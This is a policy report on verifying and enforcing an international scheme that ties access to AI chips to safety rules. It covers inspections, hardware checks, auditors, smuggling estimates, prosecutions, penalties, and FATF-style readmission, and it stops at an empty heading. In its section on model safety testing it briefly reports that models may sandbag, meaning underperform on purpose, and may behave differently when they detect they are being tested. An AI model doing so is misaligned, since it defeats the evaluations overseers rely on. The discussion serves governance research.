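Inspectors could also check network traffic, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic as well. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to the outside could still serve customers, but would be little use for a large training run.

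Inspectors can get more detailed evidence about declared training by rerunning a sample of it. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights and a record of the data used since the last copy. It gives the inspectors a short code computed from each copy, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights and compare the results. This can show that the declared training took place, but it can't rule out other activity, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

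### How far off these methods are

The table lists the main methods for checking chips and computing. The time estimates assume that somebody pays for the work.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and serial-number samples | Declared chips are present | In use | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that staff know about | Usable, with unclear effectiveness | Available now |
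| Ping checks | Rough location of a running chip | Prototype; Nvidia developing its own | About a year |
| Power and current sensors | Limits on computing; departures from declared work | Laboratory tests on a few chips | No firm estimate |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Whether a chip did its declared work | Design | Under two years to build and test |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Number of operations | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |
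| Rerunning samples of training | Declared training took place | Early protocols; no jointly trusted data centre | Several years |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread. If work started in 2027, that would be between 2032 and 2035. By then, refusing to supply chips may put much less pressure on buyers, since Huawei could be filling large orders by about 2030. Suppliers that want to use their influence while they have it would have to check compliance mainly through visits, registries and external sensors. Scher and Thiergart are not very worried about this, because more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

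Experts disagree widely about the harder methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assessment assumes that developers would be able to spread training across many small sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for checks built into hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might try to tamper, since a seal that would stop a company may not stop an intelligence agency.

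### Whether the model is safe

Even if all these methods worked, they would not prove Arvenia's last claim. Inspectors could know which chips trained a model and for how long, and still not know how much the model would help someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

Developers and government institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities. They give a model difficult tasks in fields such as biology or hacking, provide suitable tools, try to get around its safeguards and compare the results with a threshold. An outside tester must also confirm that it has the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both the tester and the developer. This would hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. An identifier computed from the weights could later be used to confirm that customers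 were using the same model.

Tests can give good evidence that a model has a dangerous capability but much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a little extra training may bring out something the testers missed. A model can also perform below its ability during a test. Harack and colleagues list this behavior, called sandbagging, as an open problem. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

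Sampling also works less well for behaviour than for chips. If a model behaves well in 300 randomly chosen conversations, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 1 per cent of all conversations. That could still mean 100,000 cases a day for a service that handles ten million conversations daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are like real ones, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Checks for missing chips avoid this problem because looking for a chip doesn't change whether it is there.

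Better tests would not settle what counts as safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could verify that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the risk. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a developer's full argument that its system is safe. They use a limit on training compute as their example instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say in detail what such an approval should involve.

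### Certifying a procedure or an outcome

An agreed body could certify that Arvenia's developers follow a procedure in which they run specified tests before release, let outsiders repeat some of them, fix serious problems and report accidents. It could instead certify an outcome, such as a very low chance that a model will help cause mass deaths.

Inspectors can check that a developer followed a procedure by reading its records and repeating its tests, and Arvenia would know in advance what it had to do. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, especially if the tests are out of date. Unlike a tanker's separate ballast tank, which keeps oil out of the ballast water by design, a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

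Everyone cares about outcomes, and certifying them would leave developers free to find better ways to achieve them. However, nobody can precisely measure the chance that a new model will cause a rare catastrophe. The certifying body would have to rely on judgement, and a supplier that wanted to refuse Arvenia for other reasons could always say that the risk was too high.

For now, a procedure is the more workable basis for access to chips, as long as the certificate covers only what the inspectors checked. The certificate could include some narrow outcomes that testers can measure, such as a maximum score on a test of hacking ability. It should also expire after a fixed period, so that Arvenia cannot keep its access based on tests that newer models have made useless.

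### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Avellar and Grunewald consider three parties that could check chip exports: the US government, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by the government. The government has too few staff and outdated technology, and an exporter would be checking its own sales. No system for accrediting independent auditors exists yet.

Independent auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them, because they may lose clients by reporting violations. The outside auditors required by the White House Accord will face this pressure if AI companies hire them directly. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much less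 likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

A chip scheme could copy this fairly cheaply. At $40,000 a chip, Arvenia's order would cost $2 billion, so a fee of 0.1 per cent would put $2 million into a fund for auditors. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that need auditing. A rule against joining a client for some years after an audit would help keep auditors independent but make them even harder to recruit.

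Auditors need access as much as independence. An auditor who only reads documents supplied by the company will probably miss deliberate deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several levels of audit. The highest includes short-notice visits, taking hardware apart and continuous monitoring for deception, but the paper reports that this level is not yet feasible.

### Checks between rivals

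Companies worry that auditors will leak their trade secrets, and governments worry that inspectors will be spies. Someone who walks through a data centre may learn who its customers are and where its security is weak, and might find a way to copy a model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which the evidence that would prove a country's compliance can also make it less secure.

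Arms control offers one way to limit what inspectors see. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. They checked containers and vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to enter the workshops. A device that records the data traffic entering and leaving a cluster would similarly let inspectors monitor the boundary, provided it did not reveal the contents.

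Each side would also have to trust the equipment. China would distrust a monitor built into an American-designed chip, and the United States would distrust one made in China. External sensors are easier to agree on because both sides can examine them. The two countries could build a batch of sensors together, take apart a random sample and install the rest.

For the most sensitive checks, Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that two rival governments could both trust, as does the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Each side would inspect the machines and help guard the building. A developer would send its model's weights in encrypted form, the machines would run only software that both sides had examined, and the inspectors would receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a rerun matched the original training. The two governments would still have to decide where to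 put the data centre, and each would worry about the other's skill at breaking into buildings and computers.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. They could visit less often once tamper-resistant hardware was ready. The treaty would also let the United States and China each do their own intelligence work.

Rivals would need to agree in advance how to handle an ambiguous result, because false alarms are certain and each side will be inclined to suspect the other. Kimpson recommends treating an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a breach. The accused country could then explain the discrepancy or let inspectors rerun the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could count refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that a country could not avoid an adverse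 finding by keeping inspectors out.

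## How would suppliers, members and outsiders cheat?

Smuggling is the best-documented way around today's chip rules. The central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Cheating by suppliers is harder to count, because a government that wants to make an exception can usually do so legally. No safety scheme for chips exists yet, so there are no cases of members cheating, but the opportunities are fairly easy to predict.

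### Suppliers that make exceptions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The same day, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The news site CyberScoop observed that the department was still prosecuting people who sold "these same technologies" to China.

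The two decisions were legally consistent, because Hao Global had no licence. But a supplier can undo more of a restriction by granting licences than smugglers can by using front companies. By the following May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If those were all H200s, they had more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by the central estimate.

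Revenue is one reason to make exceptions. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), though he maintained that the company had complied with the rules. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

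Officials may hesitate to refuse licences to Nvidia because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the president's support. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice while Huang was briefly away from the job, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

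Suppliers might also cheat for diplomatic reasons. Suppose Arvenia fails its safety assessment while it is negotiating to host a supplier's naval base. The supplier could sell it chips anyway, but calling the failure a minor defect and issuing the certificate would attract less attention, because the sale would appear to follow the rules. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India's exemption publicly in 2008.

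### Members that excuse their own developers

Once certified, Arvenia has its own reasons to cheat. Its regulator might give the country's largest developer extra months to finish a test, or accept the developer's word that it has fixed a fault. Each decision could look reasonable, and an assessor who reads only Arvenia's laws would find nothing wrong.

Military projects are a bigger gap. Trager and colleagues left them out of their proposal because they expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought military arms control would be slower. They hoped civilian rules would serve as a testing ground. But the exemption would let Arvenia remove a project from the scheme by transferring it to the defence ministry, and the developer could later sell a civilian version of the model.

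Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The IAEA's model agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection to fuel naval reactors if it does not use the material in weapons. A chip scheme could avoid this gap by keeping every imported chip under inspection, whoever uses it. Defence ministries would resist, and some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

A member can also neglect its customs checks. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules, according to Fortune (2025). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods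 that only pass through a port, but seldom by a factor of six. A transit country earns money from the trade and bears little of the risk, so it has a free rider's incentive to enforce the rules weakly.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The most thorough estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which approaches the quantity from both ends of the trade.

Epoch AI's export-side estimate starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing in 2024 and 2025, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more and is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a middle value of 25 per cent. The result is about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

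At the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers, which gives about 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates gives a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, extended that estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of all three estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

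| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took part of its method for counting sales inside China from CNAS. Two cases also supply about nine-tenths of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's data centres accounted for only about 86,000 of them. Nobody has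 proved in court that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

The amounts traced directly are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

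Smuggling looks larger relative to lawful supply when measured by computing power than by number of chips. Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, roughly seven times the CNAS estimate of smuggled chips. But most of the legal chips were models that Nvidia had weakened to meet the export rules. By the end of 2025, China had acquired computing power equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s through legal imports and its own factories. The central estimate of smuggled computing power is about half that amount, and the top of the range exceeds it.

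None of this includes rented computers. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The November 2026 rule on offshore data centres now restricts such arrangements, at least on a large scale. CBS News also found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A supplier that checks only where a buyer has its headquarters would miss the Chinese ownership.

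### The prosecutions

The largest case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

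Other cases are smaller. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced the October arrest of a technology company's owner over servers worth more than $300 million. In 2025, Singapore charged three people in a case involving $390 million of transactions. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China.

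Few of these cases have reached sentencing. A California court sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day in prison in June 2026, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

Fines may not deter smugglers. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $100 million order could earn a smuggler $50 million to $100 million before expenses. If the authorities catch one smuggler in four, the fine has to be four times the profit, or $200 million to $400 million, to wipe out the average profit from smuggling. American law generally caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, which here is $200 million. The threat of prison also helps deter people whom American police can reach, but selling these chips is not a crime in China.

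The enforcers are also short of money. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security spent about $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. CNAS recommended paying rewards to whistleblowers, which the resulting fines could cover.

### A rival supplier with easier terms

Smuggling is expensive and unreliable, so a government would much rather buy openly from another supplier. China has been preparing to be that supplier. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. China presents the organization as a way to share AI with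 developing countries. Its appeal to Arvenia would depend on what it offered and what China asked in return.

China has also drafted new export controls. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would add 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or essential infrastructure.

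The exemptions matter more to a country like Arvenia. The draft covers restricted models that a company installs abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases is also exempt. Arvenia could therefore keep using most Chinese AI services and published models without passing a safety test. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the draft as routine and not directed at any particular country, though it would give Beijing more power to respond to American restrictions with its own.

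A rival supplier can push a strict group to weaken its safety standard. Suppose the group's chips and services are worth 10 a year to Arvenia, and complying with its rules costs 3. China offers a package worth 6 with no safety rules, so Arvenia chooses the strict group and gains 7. If Huawei's chips improve and the Chinese package becomes worth 8, the strict group has to improve its offer or cut the cost of compliance to 2 to match it. It could pay for Arvenia's tests, but dropping some of them would often be easier.

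For now, the shortage of Huawei chips limits what China can offer, especially to a country that wants to train frontier models. Some of China's aims also overlap with those of a safety scheme. Its commerce ministry said the draft controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. The United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September 2026. Scher and colleagues would make China a joint leader of the agreement, which would remove the main alternative supplier but give China a veto.

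### Promises, renewals and rented chips

The promise by Nuclear Suppliers Group members not to undercut each other's export refusals helps when suppliers are honest but badly informed. It doesn't stop a supplier from quietly certifying a favoured buyer, because there is no refusal to report. Suppliers would also have to share their approvals and the test results behind them. Even then, a small supplier would find it hard to challenge the United States.

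Trager and colleagues would give members time to change their laws before making enforcement a condition of membership. That condition would restrain a supplier of middling importance more than the only maker of an essential machine, and would least restrain a country that also defends the other members. A safety body might therefore withdraw Arvenia's certificate for an offence that it would overlook in the United States.

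Licences that expire address the reluctance to punish. Arvenia's friends can delay a decision to revoke a permanent licence, but an annual licence ends unless somebody decides to renew it. CNAS suggests a similar rule for location, under which foreign owners would periodically prove that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing more. But a hostile official could then punish an honest buyer by not processing the paperwork. Renewal should therefore be automatic after a clean inspection, and inspectors should have a deadline.

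Renting out supervised computers instead of selling chips gives a supplier much quicker control, and Arvenia cannot smuggle a machine that is in another country. But front companies can rent computers as well as buy them, so the cloud company must find out who its customers really are. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs such "know your customer" checks even to enforce its existing policies. Renting also leaves the finished model with the customer. If the cloud company had closed the account of the engineers in Malaysia after their training run, they could still have flown home with the weights.

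### Deposits and rising penalties

A deposit would make cheating expensive even when chips have become easier to get elsewhere. Let *B* be a sum that Arvenia pays into a fund and loses if inspectors catch it cheating. The earlier condition for staying honest becomes

*p*[*T*(*v* − *c*) + *B*] ≥ *c*.

Suppose access is worth 4, compliance costs 3, and exclusion lasts three years. Without a deposit, inspectors had to catch Arvenia every time. With a deposit of 3, equal to one year's compliance costs, catching it half the time is enough:

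0.5 × [3 × (4 − 3) + 3] = 3.

Suppliers could pay deposits too. In the earlier example, a supplier earned $1 billion by selling to an unsafe buyer and lost $600 million through the added risk, so it gained $400 million overall. A deposit of more than $400 million would remove the incentive to sell if the sale was certain to be discovered. If the chance of discovery was only 50%, the deposit would have to exceed $800 million.

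Both calculations assume that a neutral party holds the money and decides who loses it. Arvenia would not trust a fund run by its chip suppliers, and Congress would be unlikely to let foreigners confiscate American money. Poor countries might also be unable to pay. A development bank could pay on their behalf, but then the bank would bear the loss when they cheated.

Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences suit a scheme in which inspectors will make mistakes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in 1990 that long-lasting arrangements for sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation water usually punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily. A late report from Arvenia might cost it a small part of its deposit, and a second might bring extra inspections. Members are more likely to impose a small penalty than a ruinous one, so the threat of a small one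 is easier to believe.

But raising penalties in steps also gives a deliberate cheat time to stockpile chips and finish its training run, which is why Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing sanctions in full at once. The agreement can combine the two approaches by sorting offences in advance. Paperwork faults would start with the lowest penalty, while an undeclared frontier training run or a refusal to admit inspectors would stop shipments the same day. The early steps should not need a vote, or Arvenia's allies could block them.

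### When a large member leaves

These penalties do little to keep in a country that is powerful enough to leave. Suppose four members control 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the chip supply, and each thinks membership is worthwhile only while the group controls at least 65 per cent. If any one of the three smaller suppliers leaves, the others still control at least 70 per cent and stay. If the largest leaves, the others control only 60 per cent, and all of them have reason to follow. The country that left also becomes a rival supplier, which gives buyers a better alternative to the group.

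Countries that pause AI development could lose their lead quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China left a joint agreement, American politicians would probably start demanding within days that the United States leave too. Scher and colleagues also estimate that an agreement that held both countries but was not enforced elsewhere might last only a couple of years before another developer caught up.

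An agreement can survive the withdrawal of a major member. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, in January 2017. The other eleven signed a revised version in March 2018 after suspending 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted. Those countries could still trade with one another, but a chip scheme without the United States would lose Nvidia and much of the equipment that chip factories need.

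A long notice period for withdrawal would give the remaining members time to find new suppliers and agree on which rules to keep. The NPT requires only three months, and a large training run can take longer. A chip agreement could require two years, keep imported chips under inspection throughout and make the departing country forfeit its deposit. A government that believed its security was at stake would probably leave despite these terms, but the other members would still have had time to prepare.

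## How could an excluded country or company get back in?

Suppose Arvenia has lost its certificate because of an undeclared training run, and its suppliers have stopped shipping chips. Losing the chips would hardly matter if Arvenia could get them back next month by apologising, but if it could never get them back, it would have no reason to reform and might buy from Huawei instead.

### How long to stay angry

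In the earlier condition for staying honest, *pT*(*v* − *c*) ≥ *c*, a longer exclusion (a larger *T*) always strengthens deterrence. But the condition doesn't cover how Arvenia behaves after inspectors catch it.

Suppose access is worth 10 in the first year and loses 1 each year as other chips improve, while compliance costs 3 a year. Arvenia's net gains from access are then 7, 6, 5 and so on, totaling 28 over seven years, after which there are no more gains. The table shows how much of this total Arvenia loses while excluded and how much it can still gain when it returns.

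| Years excluded | Gains lost | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Gains left on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.43 | 21 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.23 | 15 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.14 | 6 |
| 7 | 28 | 0.11 | 0 |

If a new law and a competent regulator would cost Arvenia 10, it would pay for them if it could return after two years, but not if it had to wait four. The longer exclusion deters more countries from cheating, but it also leads those that suppliers catch to stay out permanently.

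The dilemma would ease if Arvenia were excluded for a short minimum period and could return as soon as it met set requirements, because a country that reforms quickly would lose little more than the minimum. The supplier would also have to stick to those requirements, neither accepting half-finished reforms to regain its sales nor adding new requirements to keep out a rival.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has one of the most developed procedures for losing and regaining good standing. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025) sets out the steps:

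1. Experts from other countries review a country's laws and how well they work.
2. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to correct them, out of the public eye.
3. If it makes too little progress, it agrees an action plan with deadlines, its government commits to the plan, and its name goes on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.
4. It reports regularly to a regional group of experts.
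5. Once it has completed the plan, the experts visit to check that the reforms are working and will last.
6. FATF's 40 members decide by consensus whether to remove it, and monitoring continues afterwards.

Many of the triggers for a review are numerical, so a government can work out in advance how close it is to one. For example, FATF has opened a review when a country got poor ratings on at least 20 of FATF's 40 recommendations, or low ratings on at least six of eleven measures of effectiveness.

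FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later, FATF's *grey list* (2026) announced that Monaco had substantially completed its plan, which included adding staff to its financial intelligence unit and seizing more suspected criminal property. A FATF delegation was due to visit in September, according to Intelligence Online's *Visite cruciale du GAFI à Monaco* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the list, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. The four had spent two to four years on the list, but FATF took only about four months to remove them after finding that they had done the work.

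That is fairly typical. U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* gives the usual stay as two to five years. South Africa took less than three years, which Daily Maverick (2025) reported was faster than the global median. It left in October 2025 with Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso. Algeria and Namibia left in June 2026, when Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the list, according to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). By October 2024 FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*.

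Some countries return to the list after leaving it. Uganda left in 2017 and was back in 2020, and Pakistan has been put on the list three times, in 2008, 2012 and 2018, according to Dawn's *There and back again*. Other countries struggle to get off the list at all. Haiti has been on it since June 2021, and all its deadlines have expired.

### What a listing costs

FATF tells banks to avoid a country, or to check customers there more closely, only if the country is on its "black list" (Iran, North Korea and Myanmar). But many banks use software that rates countries by risk, and grey-listing can move a country's payments from automatic processing to slow manual checks. Some banks drop customers in grey-listed countries altogether.

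*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that gray-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in a sample of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies. People often quote this figure without mentioning that it is quarterly. A fall of that size lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9 per cent of a year's output. Inflows recovered fairly quickly after the initial drop.

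Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) give a newer, smaller estimate in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* They compared each country's flows around the time of its listing with the flows expected from its own economy and world conditions. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and the estimated total cost was about 1.1 per cent of annual GDP. Flows also dropped suddenly in the quarter when FATF published the listing, although banks could often predict it. This suggests that the formal listing has an effect beyond the news that a country's controls are weak.

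However, U4 cites a study by Mariani and Nel that found no evidence that capital flows had shrunk in African countries such as Uganda, Ethiopia and Tunisia after earlier listings. Some money may also have moved to informal channels that the statistics miss.

The most important result for readmission is that removal restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks face fixed costs in rebuilding a relationship they have closed. Arvenia might also recover only part of what it lost. Its suppliers could resume shipments the day it regained its certificate, but a cloud company that had cancelled a data centre there might have built it somewhere else. The real *T* would then be longer than the official one, which would help deterrence but make reform less rewarding.

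### Who ends up on the list

RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* cites a study finding that the poorest countries are the most likely to be on the FATF's grey list. Their governments have to pay for financial investigators out of the same budget as food, health and basic security. In Senegal, observers blamed slow progress on a lack of expertise and money for training. When Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands joined the list in June 2025, it included twelve African countries and only three places in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell about twice as much after listing in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones.

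FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024 it announced that it would prioritize reviewing its own members, rich countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). It would review the least developed countries only if they posed a significant risk, and could give them two years instead of one to improve before listing them. It expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed.

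A chip scheme could set a similar threshold. A country with 500 chips and no AI regulator is unlikely to train a frontier model, and excluding it would mostly hurt its hospitals and universities. Arvenia, with 50,000 chips, would have to meet the full standard.

The grey list is a milder penalty than Arvenia faces, because a listed country can still use the world's banks while it reforms. It is therefore better evidence for a public warning stage before exclusion than for readmission after a complete cut-off.

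### Two American lists

The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies that it could not confirm as legitimate buyers, usually because its officials could not complete an end-use check, a visit to see whether a buyer has the goods and uses them as promised. Exporters can still sell to a listed company, but they lose some licensing exemptions and need a signed statement from the buyer. A company comes off the list when the bureau completes the check and is satisfied with what it finds.

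A company willing to receive inspectors could still stay on the list because its government would not let them in. In October 2022 the bureau adopted a policy to pressure those governments. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the bureau would start adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a check, it would start moving the company to the Entity List, which has much harsher consequences.

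The policy got results in China but not in Russia. That December the bureau removed about 25 Chinese companies after completing checks, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Moscow had not allowed checks. In August 2023 it removed 33 more companies, 27 of them Chinese. The announcement came days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing, so diplomacy may have influenced the timing.

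Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on the Entity List, and the bureau often presumes it will refuse. A listed company can petition for removal to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, and the rules provide no administrative appeal. Removals are much rarer than additions. The government often adds dozens of companies at once but usually removes only one or a few.

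The United States listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine replaced its leaders, began leaving dozens of undemocratic countries and was off the list by October. The United States had also listed a Chinese police forensics institute over the treatment of Uyghurs, but removed it in November 2023 as part of a deal in which China promised to act against fentanyl. An excluded company that compares these cases can't tell whether it should change its conduct or wait for a diplomatic deal.

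The Chinese telecoms company ZTE paid much more to return. In April 2018 the United States banned it from buying American parts because it had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon stopped most of its operations. The ban ended in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow in case of further breaches, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors for ten years. These were strong terms for a probation, but President Trump had linked lifting the ban to trade talks and his relationship with China's president, which made it look as if ZTE also had political help.

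### India waits

After India's nuclear test in 1974, many suppliers refused to sell it reactors and fuel. To regain access, India would have had to give up its weapons and open all its nuclear sites to inspection, which it never did.

In 2005 the United States offered easier terms. India would separate its civilian and military programmes, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection and continue its voluntary pause in testing. Because the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could hold up the deal, but they gave way under heavy American pressure. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rule, although India had neither joined the NPT nor agreed to stop making material for bombs.

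The exemption probably put more Indian reactors under inspection than continued refusal would have. But other excluded countries learned from it that a large and friendly country might not have to meet the published condition if it waited long enough. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. If a chip scheme made an exception for a big customer, smaller customers would also find it harder to believe that its requirements were final.

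### Libya and Iran

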